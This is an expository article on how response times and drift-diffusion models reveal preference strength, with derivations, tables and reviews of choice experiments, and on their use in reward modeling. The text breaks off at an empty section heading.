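# Response Times and Evidence-Accumulation Models as Evidence of Preference Strength

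## What a choice leaves out and what its timing adds

Response time is how long a person takes to choose after two options appear. Psychologists, and more recently economists and computer scientists, use it to study preferences because people tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. A single choice shows which of two options a person prefers, as Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) point out in *Revealed strength of preference*, but it does not show how confident the person was or how likely they would be to give the same answer again. Response time provides some of that missing information. Psychologists connect choices and response times with evidence-accumulation models, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold that triggers a choice. Since 2024, computer scientists have used these models to estimate preferences from fewer questions and to train AI systems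 on human judgments.

### Utility and noisy choice

Utility is a number that represents how much a person values an option. If people always chose the option with the higher utility, their choices between pairs would show the order of the utilities but not the size of the gaps between them. But *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites extensive evidence that people often choose differently when offered the same options again.

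In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people judge chatbot answers, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They did so 74% of the time when they had first rated that answer "much better", and 59% of the time when they had rated it only "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the gap could be due to chance, but its direction is consistent with decades of research. For example, when Mosteller and Nogee offered people bets in 1951, people chose the better bet more often as the difference in utility grew.

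So the inconsistency is useful. If someone picks tea over coffee 95 times in 100, the preference is probably stronger than that of someone who picks tea 60 times in 100. The standard way to turn such frequencies into utilities is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952. It makes the chance of choosing option A over option B a logistic function of the utility difference:

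$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

Suppose tea has a utility of 2 for some person and coffee a utility of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives the probability of choosing tea as 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. An observer who sees this person choose tea 73 times in 100 can take the natural logarithm of the odds, 73 to 27, and recover a difference of about 1.

The formula uses only the difference between the two utilities, so adding ten to both does not change the choice probabilities. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) also note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the model cannot represent circular preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors. The noise sets the unit of utility. If the tea drinker became twice as erratic while liking both drinks as much as before, the utility difference would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the share of tea choices would fall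 to 62%. Preference strength here therefore means the size of the utility difference between two options for one person, relative to the noise in that person's choices.

### Two limits of choice data

Frequencies stop being informative once a preference is strong. The table follows from the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Utility difference | Chance of choosing the better option | Chance of choosing it 100 times out of 100 |
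|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | practically zero |
| 1 | 73% | practically zero |
| 2 | 88% | practically zero |
| 4 | 98.2% | 16% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 78% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

Increasing the difference in value from 1 to 2 adds 15 percentage points to the probability of choosing the preferred option, while increasing it from 6 to 8 adds about a fifth of a point. Even an experimenter who asked the same question a hundred times would most likely see the same option chosen every time, whether the difference was 6 or 8.

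*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) illustrates the problem with an online shop that shows customers one product at a time and records whether they buy or skip. Customers skip almost everything, so the shop cannot tell a product the customer nearly bought from one the customer would never consider. The paper makes this precise for choice-only estimators, which estimate preferences from choices alone, without response times. These estimators weight each question in proportion to the variance of its answer, and that variance falls toward zero as the preference grows stronger. By the formula above, an answer at a difference of 6 counts about one eightieth as much as an answer at a difference of 1.

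The other limit is practical, because few people who collect preferences ask the same question a hundred times. The largest collections, which are used to train reward models, hardly repeat questions at all. A reward model is usually a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score representing the response's utility. Developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then adjust the network to maximize the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula, with scores in place of utilities, gives to the recorded choices. They can then train a language model to write responses that score well.

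In a typical reward-modeling dataset, each response is compared with one other response, once. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, where visitors' votes supplied more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, plenty to estimate 130 scores. Cost is a large part of the reason reward-modeling datasets have so few judgments per response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of the InstructGPT models, reports that most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each, to save money. More recent datasets do somewhat better. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected three to five judgments on each of more than 40,000 samples. But those judgments come from different people,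 so a split vote may mean that each person found the choice close, or that they held firm but different opinions.

One answer isn't enough to work out how often a person would give it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, treat this as a basic objection to reading strength off Bradley–Terry scores. The objection is not quite decisive, because a reward model pools evidence across pairs. Thousands of comparisons that each pair a polite answer with a rude one work somewhat like repetitions of one question, and the network can learn from them that, for example, politeness wins 90% of the time. The strength it assigns to any particular pair then depends entirely on how well it generalizes from other pairs.

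### Why strength matters

Preference strength doesn't matter when choosing the better of two certain outcomes, but it does when outcomes are uncertain. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, describe an AI system that must choose between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe.

Put numbers on it. The risky action has a 90% chance of a good outcome and a 10% chance of a terrible one. Two people both rank good above mediocre above terrible. For one of them the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, so the gamble is worth 9 on average and beats the safe 5. For the other they are 10, 9.5 and 0. The gamble is still worth 9, and now it loses to the safe 9.5. A system that knew only the rankings would have to treat both people alike, and would get one of them wrong. (The sum assumes that the utilities behind a person's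 noisy choices are also the right numbers to average over a gamble, which is a further claim about people and not a consequence of the Bradley–Terry formula.)

A developer faces a similar trade-off even when every outcome is certain. One version of a chatbot might correct a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another improves the style of its answers on two. Whitfill and Slocum observe that a dataset of bare choices counts each improvement as one win, so the second version comes out ahead two to one. Knowing the strength of preferences also helps a model generalize. If a person strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, they probably prefer B to C, even if they were never asked to compare the two.

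Some datasets ask people directly how strongly they prefer one response to another. Wang and colleagues had annotators choose among six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. Annotators at one vendor tended to report strong preferences, while those at a second vendor, who handled the multilingual part, more often reported slight ones. The vendors may have trained their staff differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the responses differed less. Either way, a "slightly better" from one group may not mean the same as a "slightly better" from the other. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked how much money an improvement would be worth, on the grounds that five dollars is five times one dollar for everybody. Their labelers reported that this added only about 6 to 10% to the time per item, but it requires people to put a dollar value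 on something they may never have thought of in terms of money.

### What the timing adds

Timing a choice requires nothing extra from the person choosing. Someone who can't stand licorice will immediately choose chocolate over it, but will pause when choosing between two good chocolate bars, and perhaps reach toward one and then the other.

In evidence-accumulation models, a person looking at the options has a stream of small impressions, such as a memory of the taste or a glance at the wrapper, and each impression favors one option or the other. The person keeps a running balance and decides when one side's lead is large enough. With licorice against chocolate, nearly every impression favors the same option, so the lead builds quickly. With two good bars, the impressions largely cancel out, so the balance drifts back and forth, and chance sometimes carries it to the option the person likes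 slightly less. Konovalov and Krajbich compare the process to a tug-of-war, in which evenly matched teams take longer to produce a winner and the weaker team sometimes wins. The same mechanism explains both the wavering and the delay. It also explains why people spend the most time on the decisions where they have the least to gain, which looks odd to an economist. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that telling two close values apart takes longer than recognizing a clear preference.

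Response times are useful for measuring preference strength because they keep changing after choice frequencies have levelled off. In the simplest diffusion model, doubling an already strong preference leaves the choice frequency close to 100% but roughly halves the average decision time. The customer who skips every product in the shop skips some faster than others, and a slow skip suggests that the customer nearly chose the product. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* found that response times helped considerably on questions where people had strong preferences but added little where preferences were weak, because the choices there already vary enough to be informative.

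A single response time is noisy evidence of preference strength. Konovalov and Krajbich imagine asking two people, Anne and Bob, whether they would rather have $25 today or $40 in two weeks. Both take the $40, Anne after 5 seconds and Bob after 10. Anne is probably more patient, since choosing the delayed sum seems to have been easier for her. But she might have been faster because she is younger, or because she followed a rule of thumb while Bob thought the choice through. Any response time also includes the time it takes to read the options and press a button, not just the time spent weighing them.

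### A short history

Dashiell reported in 1937 that people choosing between colors were slower when the choice was close. The evidence-accumulation theory came from research on memory rather than preference. *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (Ratcliff, 1978) proposed that people recognize an item they have seen before by accumulating evidence toward one boundary for a match and another for a non-match. A year later Tyebjee linked response latency to the strength of people's preferences between brands, and in the 1980s Busemeyer and colleagues applied accumulation models to economic choices.

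Most economists had long identified preferences with choices and took an interest in response times only later. Rubinstein argued in 2007 that response times help to separate instinctive choices from reasoned ones, and in the following decade Krajbich, Clithero, Fudenberg and others fitted diffusion models to choices about food, money and risk. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) highlights one advantage of the diffusion model for economists, which is that it reduces to the logit model they already use when response times are discarded. For a choice between two options, the logit model is the Bradley–Terry formula.

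The same overlap made it easier to bring response times into machine learning. In 2024, *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* applied them to bandit problems, in which a system chooses its questions one after another, and described itself as the first work to do so. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended this to reward models, including neural networks, trained on previously collected data. Two papers from May 2026 address differences between people. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses response times to adapt a model to kinds of people absent from its training data, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses them to estimate an average preference across many labelers.

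### What strength does not mean

Even for one person, the strength of a preference can differ from its importance. Whitfill and Slocum compare two improvements to a chatbot's answer, removing an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone would choose the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements about the same large difference in score. Response times may not show which improvement matters more either, because a reader spots a typo at a glance but might need longer to notice that a dosage is wrong.

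A strength of 3 for Anne and 1 for Bob also doesn't show that Anne would gain more welfare from getting her way. Each number is measured relative to the person's own noise, so if Anne is steady and Bob erratic, they could care equally about the result and Anne's preference would still appear stronger. Researchers can put people on a common scale by convention, as Whitfill and Slocum do when they divide each labeler's valuations by their standard deviation, but this imposes the same spread on everyone. Averages across people have the same problem. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* describes its target, the mean of the labelers' individual drifts, as the utilitarian criterion. That mean measures total welfare only if one unit of drift represents the same amount of welfare for every labeler, which neither choices nor response times can establish.

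## How the drift-diffusion model links choice and decision time

The drift-diffusion model calculates how often a person will choose each option and how long the choices will take. It does this from the average speed of the running balance and its distance from the two limits that trigger a choice. Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*, trace the simplest version, in which the limits never move, back through Ratcliff to Stone in 1960 and Wald in 1947.

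### The process step by step

The total starts at 0 when the person begins to weigh the options. After $t$ units of time it stands at

$$W_t = vt + B_t$$

Here $v$ is the drift, the average speed and direction of the accumulation. $B_t$ is standard Brownian motion, a continuous random path that also starts at 0. Its change over any interval is independent of its earlier path and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance equal to the interval's length.

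Two boundaries lie at $+a$ and $-a$. The decision time $T$ is the time at which the total first reaches one of them. The person chooses the first option ($z = +1$) if the total reaches $+a$ and the second ($z = -1$) if it reaches $-a$. The response time is $T$ plus the non-decision time, which covers reading the options and pressing a button.

A computer can simulate the process in small steps. With a drift of 1 and steps of 0.1 time units, each step moves the total by 0.1 on average, but the random part has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so nearly four steps in ten move against the drift. The drift eventually outweighs the noise because its effect grows in proportion to time, while the noise grows only with the square root of time. *A reinforcement learning diffusion decision model for value-based decisions* likewise describes the accumulated evidence as becoming more reliable over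 time.

Researchers first used the model for judgments with a correct answer, such as whether dots on a screen are moving left or right, where the drift depends on the dots. A choice between two snacks has no correct answer to set the drift. Fudenberg and colleagues consider it natural to assume that each snack produces a signal with a drift equal to its utility, and that the person accumulates the difference between the signals, so that $v = u_A - u_B$. This is a substantive assumption about people because it requires drifts to add up. If the drift is 1 for A against B and 0.5 for B against C, it must be 1.5 for A against C.

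The equation has no separate term for the amount of noise. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision*, divide both the drift and the boundary by the size of the noise. This works because nobody observes the evidence itself, and the predictions depend only on these ratios. Drift therefore already measures preference strength, in the sense of a utility difference relative to noise.

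### Strength and caution

A larger drift makes choices both faster and more consistent. A higher boundary also makes them more consistent, but slower, because the person waits for more evidence. In their review of the model, Ratcliff and McKoon use experiments to separate the effects of drift and boundary. Making a judgment harder lowered the quality of the evidence, whereas telling people to be quick or accurate changed how much evidence they required before answering.

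For someone with a drift of 1 and a boundary of 1, the formulas derived below give an 88% chance of choosing the preferred option and a mean decision time of 0.76. Doubling the drift raises the chance to 98% and cuts the mean time to 0.48. Doubling the boundary instead also raises the chance to 98%, but increases the mean time to 1.93. So a cautious person with a mild preference and a less cautious person with a strong one can choose their preferred option equally often. Their choices alone could not distinguish them, however many were observed, but the cautious person would take four times as long on average.

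### One formula behind the results

Write $p_v(z,t)$ for the joint density of giving answer $z$ at time $t$ when the drift is $v$. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* starts from a comparison with the same process at zero drift:

$$p_v(z,t) = p_0(z,t)\; e^{\,avz - v^2t/2}$$

The paper derives this from Girsanov's theorem, a standard result on how a change of drift alters the probabilities of random paths. Splitting the path into short steps shows why it holds. Over a step of length $d$, the change in the total, $x$, is normal with variance $d$ and mean $vd$ with drift or 0 without it. The density of $x$ with drift divided by its density without drift is $e^{vx - v^2d/2}$, because the squared terms in $x$ cancel. The steps are independent, so these ratios multiply along the path and their exponents add. The lengths $d$ sum to $t$, and the changes $x$ sum to the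 total's final position, $az$.

The factor depends only on where and when the path ended. So if the boundary is known, recording the entire running total would reveal no more about the drift than knowing the choice and the decision time.

### Choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula

At zero drift, every path to $+a$ has an equally likely mirror image that reaches $-a$ at the same moment. Each answer therefore has probability one half, whatever the decision time, and $p_0(z,t) = \tfrac{1}{2}f_0(t)$, where $f_0$ is the density of decision times at zero drift. Substituting this gives

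$$p_v(z,t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, f_0(t)\; e^{\,avz}\; e^{-v^2t/2}$$

The answer appears only in the factor $e^{avz}$, so the two answers have probabilities in the ratio $e^{av}$ to $e^{-av}$:

$$P(z=+1) = \frac{e^{av}}{e^{av}+e^{-av}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a utility difference of $2av$. With boundaries at $\pm\tfrac{1}{2}$, the convention in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, the Bradley–Terry difference is exactly the drift. With $a = 1$, as in Sawarni and colleagues, it is twice the drift. The average answer is the probability of $+1$ minus the probability of $-1$, which works out as the hyperbolic tangent:

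$$E[z] = \tanh(av)$$

It runs from 0, when the person picks each option half the time, to 1, when they always pick the first.

Since the joint density splits into a factor for the answer and a factor for the time, $z$ and $T$ are independent given $v$ and $a$. Choosing the less-liked option therefore takes as long on average as choosing the preferred one. This is because drift makes each path to the worse option $e^{-2av}$ times as likely as its mirror image, however long the path is. Real data often don't fit this prediction, and Fudenberg and colleagues cite the common finding that correct responses are faster than errors as a reason to let the boundaries change over time.

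The independence also applies only to one person answering one question. When easy and hard questions are mixed, slow answers will be less consistent than fast ones because more of the slow answers come from the hard questions.

### Mean decision time and a useful identity

Adding the joint density over the two answers gives the density of the decision time, $\cosh(av)\,e^{-v^2t/2}f_0(t)$. The exponential shrinks the density by a larger factor at longer times, especially when the drift is large. Echenique and colleagues use this to prove that a person with a preference (nonzero drift) is more likely to have decided by any given deadline than a person without one (zero drift). The density is the same for $v$ and $-v$, so the decision time gives information about the strength of a preference but not its direction.

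The mean needs very little calculation. When the person decides, the total stands at $az$. The noise contributes nothing to it on average, and the drift contributes $v$ per unit of time, so the average final total must be $v$ times the average decision time: $aE[z] = vE[T]$. (The argument is due to Wald.) Rearranged, it says

$$\frac{E[z]}{E[T]} = \frac{v}{a} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad E[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

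As the drift approaches zero, $\tanh(av)$ approaches $av$ and the mean time approaches $a^2$. The boundary $a$ is therefore the square root of the mean time a person takes to choose between equally good options. Someone who takes 4 seconds on average has a boundary of 2, with time measured in seconds.

The identity lets researchers estimate drift relative to the boundary from two averages. More consistent choices increase $E[z]$ and faster responses decrease $E[T]$, so either one raises the ratio $E[z]/E[T]$. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* and Sawarni and colleagues both build their estimators on this identity.

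The table gives the predictions for a boundary of 1. The standard deviations come from a formula in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016).

| Drift $v$ | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean decision time | Standard deviation of decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.816 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.924 | 0.742 |
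| 1 | 0.881 | 0.762 | 0.584 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.482 | 0.321 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.332 | 0.189 |

When the drift rises from 2 to 3, the choice probability hardly changes, but the mean decision time falls by about 31%. Once $\tanh(av)$ is close to 1, the mean time is close to $a/v$, so doubling a strong preference roughly halves the mean time.

At the top of the table, by contrast, going from no preference to a drift of 0.5 raises the choice probability by 23 percentage points but shortens the mean time by less than 8%. Palmer and colleagues found that consistency is halfway between chance and perfection when $av$ is about 0.55, but the mean decision time falls halfway to its minimum only when $av$ is about 1.92, roughly 3.5 times as large. They used this ratio to test the model on visual judgments, since other models predict different ratios.

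### How much information the time adds

Fisher information measures how precisely one can estimate an unknown quantity, here the drift, from data. With $n$ independent answers that each provide information $I$, the smallest achievable standard error is about $1/\sqrt{nI}$ when $n$ is large.

The logarithm of the joint density is $avz - v^2t/2$ plus terms that do not involve $v$. The information is minus the average of its second derivative with respect to $v$. That derivative is simply $-t$, so an answer together with its decision time carries information $E[T]$. An answer alone carries $a^2(1-\tanh^2(av))$, which is $a^2$ times the variance of the choice. For a boundary of 1:

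| Drift $v$ | Choice alone | Added by the time | Choice and time together | Together, relative to choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.786 | 0.138 | 0.924 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.342 | 0.762 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.411 | 0.482 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.322 | 0.332 | 34 |

The last column equals $\sinh(2av)/(2av)$, which grows exponentially with drift. Most of that growth comes from the sharp drop in the information choices provide, since response times add about the same amount of information at drifts of 1, 2 and 3. Sawarni and colleagues find a similar pattern for linear reward models, where the error of the usual choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

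In terms of questions asked, the difference is large. To estimate a drift of 2 with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 57 untimed answers or 9 timed ones. For a drift of 3 it takes about 400 untimed answers or 12 timed ones. Among those 400 answers the person would be expected to pick the worse option just once, so nearly everything the experimenter learned about strength would hang on one slip. (With so few slips the large-sample formula is only a rough guide.)

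When a preference is weak, the choice carries more information about it than the response time does. The two columns cross at a drift of about 1.09, where the person picks the better option 90% of the time, and above that the time carries more. Stafford (2020) reached a compatible conclusion about comparing groups of people. Under typical experimental settings, accuracy could be more sensitive than response time, though fitting a decision model to both greatly reduced the number of participants needed.

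In *Using Information Theory to Measure Psychophysical Performance*, Stone (2021) studied judgments of stimuli rather than preferences and found that reaction times and binary responses together provided substantially more information than the sum of their separate contributions. This cannot happen in the simple drift-diffusion model, because choice and time are independent given the drift, so together they can provide at most that sum. Unless the extra information is a product of how Stone estimated it, choice and time must have been related in some way that the simple model leaves out.

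Because a timed answer carries information $E[T]$ about the drift, each second of deliberation yields the same amount whether the question is close or lopsided. Lopsided questions yield less information per answer, but people decide them proportionally faster. Every question also takes some non-decision time for reading the options and responding, which adds no information, so anyone paying people by the hour learns more about the drift from close questions. If non-decision time is half a second and the boundary is 1, with time in seconds, a question with a drift of 0.5 yields 0.65 units of information per second of total response time, and a question with a drift of 3 yields 0.40.

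### Why one response time is still a noisy measure

These results all concern mean decision times, and individual times vary widely around the mean. Srivastava and colleagues show that the standard deviation at zero drift is $\sqrt{2/3}$ times the mean, or 82% of it, whatever the boundary. At a drift of 3 and a boundary of 1, it is still 57% of the mean. The mean times for drifts of 2 and 3 differ by 0.15, which is less than half the standard deviation at a drift of 2. A person with no preference would decide within 0.332, the mean time for a drift of 3, about one time in six.

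The density formula can be used to calculate how strongly a single timed answer supports one drift over another. Suppose the boundary is 1 and a person chooses the first option at time $t$. The probability of this under a drift of 3, divided by its probability under a drift of 2, is $e^{1-2.5t}$. An answer at 0.2 therefore favors the stronger preference by 1.65 to 1. Even an instantaneous answer would favor it by only 2.7 to 1, which is more than the 1.02 to 1 from the choice alone but still far from conclusive. Slow answers can be stronger evidence. An answer at 2 would favor the weaker preference by about 55 to 1, although answers that slow would be very rare at either drift.

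For repeated answers to the same question, the correct procedure is to average the choices and the times separately before dividing. Applying the identity to each answer, by computing $az/T$ and then averaging, exaggerates the drift because a few very fast answers produce very large ratios. At a drift of 2 and a boundary of 1, the average of the individual ratios is about 2.9.

### What has to be known in advance

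The comparison of information assumes that the boundary is known. If it is unknown but the same for every question, the identity still gives $v/a$, which preserves the order and relative sizes of the preferences. Comparing people is riskier because their boundaries may differ. The cautious person in the earlier example has a drift of 1 and a boundary of 2, and the less cautious one has a drift of 2 and a boundary of 1. Choices alone would show no difference between them, but their values of $v/a$ are 0.5 and 2, so an analyst who assumed that they shared a boundary would infer a fourfold difference in strength when the real difference is twofold.

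Repeated choices can solve this problem, because they give the product $av$, while the identity gives the ratio $v/a$. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives the drift. For the cautious person, the product is 2 and the ratio is 0.5, so the drift is 1, the correct value. With a constant boundary, the drift calculated this way is what Fudenberg and colleagues call the revealed drift. This method requires enough repetitions, or enough similar questions, to estimate a choice frequency.

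Non-decision time matters most for strong preferences, because those decisions are short. Suppose non-decision time is half a second and the boundary is 1. An analyst who forgets to subtract the non-decision time would estimate a drift of 3 as 1.2 and a drift of 0.5 as 0.32, so a sixfold difference shrinks to less than fourfold. An analyst who overestimates non-decision time by a tenth of a second would estimate a drift of 3 as 4.3. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* reports that not knowing the non-decision time had a negligible effect on its method, but that method only had to identify the best option, not measure how far ahead it was. Sawarni and colleagues warn that with text, non-decision time may depend on what people are reading, in which case no single correction would fit every question.

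Finally, the model has to be right, which cannot be checked from the averages for a single question. For any mean decision time and any choice frequency strictly between 50% and 100%, some drift and some constant boundary fit both exactly. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore base their test on the full distribution of decision times.

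## Experiments that compare decision speed with preference strength

To test whether people decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, an experimenter needs a measure of preference strength that does not come from the response times. The best measures come from a separate task, such as rating each option beforehand or naming a price for it. Many experimenters calculate strength from the same choices they timed, which gives weaker evidence.

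### Food choices and separate ratings

In *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010) studied eight students at the California Institute of Technology who had not eaten for three hours. In each of two sessions, the students rated snacks on a five-point scale by how much they wanted to eat them, then made 750 choices between pairs with different ratings. They knew that at the end they would have to eat what they had picked in one of those choices. Each pair appeared for a fiftieth of a second, and the students answered by looking toward the side where the snack they preferred had been. The display was too brief for them to look back and forth between the snacks, which is central to the attentional model of Krajbich, Armel and Rangel. In one session the experimenters told them to answer only once they were sure, and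 in the other to answer as fast as they could.

In the unhurried session, the mean response time fell 16%, from 616 milliseconds for snacks rated one point apart to 517 for snacks rated four points apart. In the hurried session it fell 7%, from 433 to 401. The students also picked the higher-rated snack more often as the gap between the ratings widened.

Time pressure seems to have weakened the relation between preference strength and response time, but response times include the time spent seeing the pictures and moving the eyes. Milosavljevic and colleagues fitted a diffusion model that put this non-decision time at an average of 379 milliseconds in the unhurried session and 350 in the hurried one. Subtracting it leaves decision times that fall by about 40% in both sessions as preferences get stronger. The hurried figure depends heavily on the estimate of non-decision time, because so little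 time is left after the subtraction. The drop would be 28% if non-decision time were 30 milliseconds shorter, and 60% if it were 30 milliseconds longer.

The ratings make this experiment good evidence of a link between decision speed and preference strength in the eight students, who each made about 1,500 choices. The experiment also supports the assumption that drift equals the utility difference, because when the researchers estimated a separate drift for each gap in the ratings, the drifts fell almost on a straight line, although there were only four gaps.

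Comparing students by speed alone would have been misleading, because the slowest student would have seemed to have the weakest preferences. That student averaged 811 milliseconds in the unhurried session, against 574 for the whole group, but was also the most consistent, choosing the higher-rated snack 97.8% of the time. The student's estimated boundary was more than two and a half times the average of the other seven.

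### Estimating strength from the choices themselves

For bets and delayed payments, researchers usually estimate utilities from people's choices. They take a formula with an adjustable number, such as a discount rate that sets how fast money loses value with delay, and find the number that best fits a person's answers. Some of the agreement between the formula and the answers comes from this fitting. If someone answered every question by tossing a coin, the method would still produce a discount rate, and that rate would usually agree with more than half of the answers.

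That calculation does not use response times, so it does not guarantee a link between speed and estimated strength, but it can exaggerate one. If a person hesitates over a question and then answers out of character, the estimated utility difference becomes smaller than the true one, and a slow answer is paired with a small difference. The formula may also be wrong for that person. The exaggeration is worst when researchers estimate utilities from choices and times together, because the fitting procedure itself assigns large differences to fast answers.

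One remedy is to estimate utilities from some of a person's choices and examine the response times of the others. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani did this in experiments on bets, which they later described in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*. The choices not used for estimation took longer, and contradicted the estimated preferences more often, when the two options had close expected utilities.

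### Money now or later

*The Allocation of Time in Decision-Making* (Chabris, Laibson and colleagues, 2009) used a much larger sample. Across two laboratory studies and one online study, 712 people each made 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Each person had a one-in-six chance of receiving what they had chosen on one of the questions. The researchers assumed that everyone within a study shared one discount rate, which they estimated from the choices themselves.

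One question offered a choice between $54 today and $55 in 117 days. At the discount rate estimated for one of the laboratory studies (0.006 per day), the delayed sum is worth 55/(1 + 0.006 × 117), or about $32 today, so the question should be easy. People took longer on average when the two values were closer. The value gap explained 51%, 50% and 61% of the variation in the questions' average response times in the three studies, after the researchers adjusted for practice and removed the slowest 2% of answers. With separate discount rates for small, medium and large rewards, the gap explained about 70%.

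Because hundreds of people shared each discount rate, one person's odd answer could hardly change it, so the exaggeration described above is unlikely. But the shared rate also means that the method assigns the same utility difference to a question for everyone in the group, even though the question may be easy for an impatient person and close for a patient one. This error would tend to hide a relation between decision speed and preference strength.

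Chabris and colleagues also estimated discount rates from response times alone. These rates had a correlation of 0.97 with the rates estimated from choices, but that figure is based on only three pairs of numbers, one for each study. With nine pairs, one for each reward size in each study, the correlation was 0.82. The researchers did not recommend replacing choices with response times.

Their explanation for the pattern was economic. People start with a rough idea of what each option is worth and improve it by thinking. More thought might change the decision when the two values look close, but it almost certainly will not when they look far apart, so in that case it makes sense to stop. The drift-diffusion model with a constant boundary predicts the same pattern without assuming that people weigh whether more thought is worthwhile, and average times like these cannot distinguish the two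 explanations.

### What a single response time can tell

Response times averaged over hundreds of people can correlate strongly with the value gap even if single response times correlate with it only weakly. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap explained 1% of the variation in single times and the rest had nothing to do with the question. Averaging each question over 200 people would divide the variance of the rest by 200, and the gap would then explain about 67% of the variation between the averages. Single times in the discounting study varied a great deal. In one of the laboratory studies, the mean was 3.4 seconds, the standard deviation was 2.8 seconds, and one answer took 59 seconds.

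In the snack experiment's unhurried session, students took an average of 99 milliseconds longer to choose between the closest pairs than between the most lopsided ones. The standard errors that Milosavljevic and colleagues report imply that one student's response times typically had a standard deviation of about 170 milliseconds. If the times were roughly normally distributed, and a student made one close choice and one lopsided choice, the close one would be slower about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. In the hurried session, the close choice would be slower about three times in five.

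Konovalov and Krajbich tested a situation much like their example of Anne and Bob, who give the same answer at different speeds. They first asked each of 61 people at Ohio State University whether to accept a bet with an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. A person who weighs losses 1.6 times as heavily as gains would be indifferent, since 12/7.5 is 1.6. Most were more averse to losses than that, and 44 of the 61 declined.

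Among those 44, people who took longer to decline tended to be less averse to losses across the experiment's 30 choices. The rank correlation was 0.43. For normally distributed data, this means that the slower of two people who declined would be the less loss-averse one about 65% of the time. With only 44 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.64. The correlation was 0.41 among the 17 who accepted the bet, but a group that small could show such a correlation by chance.

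The measure of loss aversion came from choices in the same experiment, including the first one. But all 44 people made the same first choice, so the choice itself could not have ranked them by loss aversion.

### Recovering preferences from many times

The ranking improves with more than one response time per person. Konovalov and Krajbich analyzed three more experiments, on bets, delayed payments and the division of money with a stranger. They split the money-division questions into those where the decider got less than the stranger under both options and those where the decider got more.

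In each dataset, the researchers took between 4 and 10 questions that most people had answered the same way and kept only the people who gave the popular answer to all of them, so their choices on those questions were identical. The first column of correlations in the table shows how closely these people's median response times on those questions tracked preferences estimated from all their choices. The other two columns show how well estimates made from response times alone, over a larger set of questions, matched the estimates from choices.

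| Choice | People | Time limit | Speed on questions with a popular answer | Diffusion model, times only | Slowest tenth, times only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets | 39 | none | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Delayed payments | 41 | 3 seconds | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Sharing, when behind | 30 | 10 seconds | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Sharing, when ahead | 30 | 10 seconds | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The method in the last column uses only each person's slowest answers. Someone with a discount rate of 0.02 per day is indifferent between $25 today and $50 in 50 days, so if that question is among a person's slowest, their discount rate is probably near 0.02. The researchers took the slowest 10% of each person's answers, found the value that would make the person indifferent in each case, and averaged these values. This worked better than the diffusion model in all four datasets, probably because quick answers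 occur at every level of preference strength, while very slow ones nearly always come from questions on which the person is nearly indifferent.

The diffusion model in the table assumed that everyone had the same boundary and non-decision time. Letting these differ between people raised three of the four correlations, the highest to 0.74, but lowered the correlation for sharing when behind to 0.09. In the delay experiment, the fitting procedure also failed to give usable estimates for 16 of 39 people. Response times without choices do not seem to contain enough information to estimate so many quantities for each person, at least with the 48 to 276 questions per person in these datasets.

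### Slow choices and changed minds

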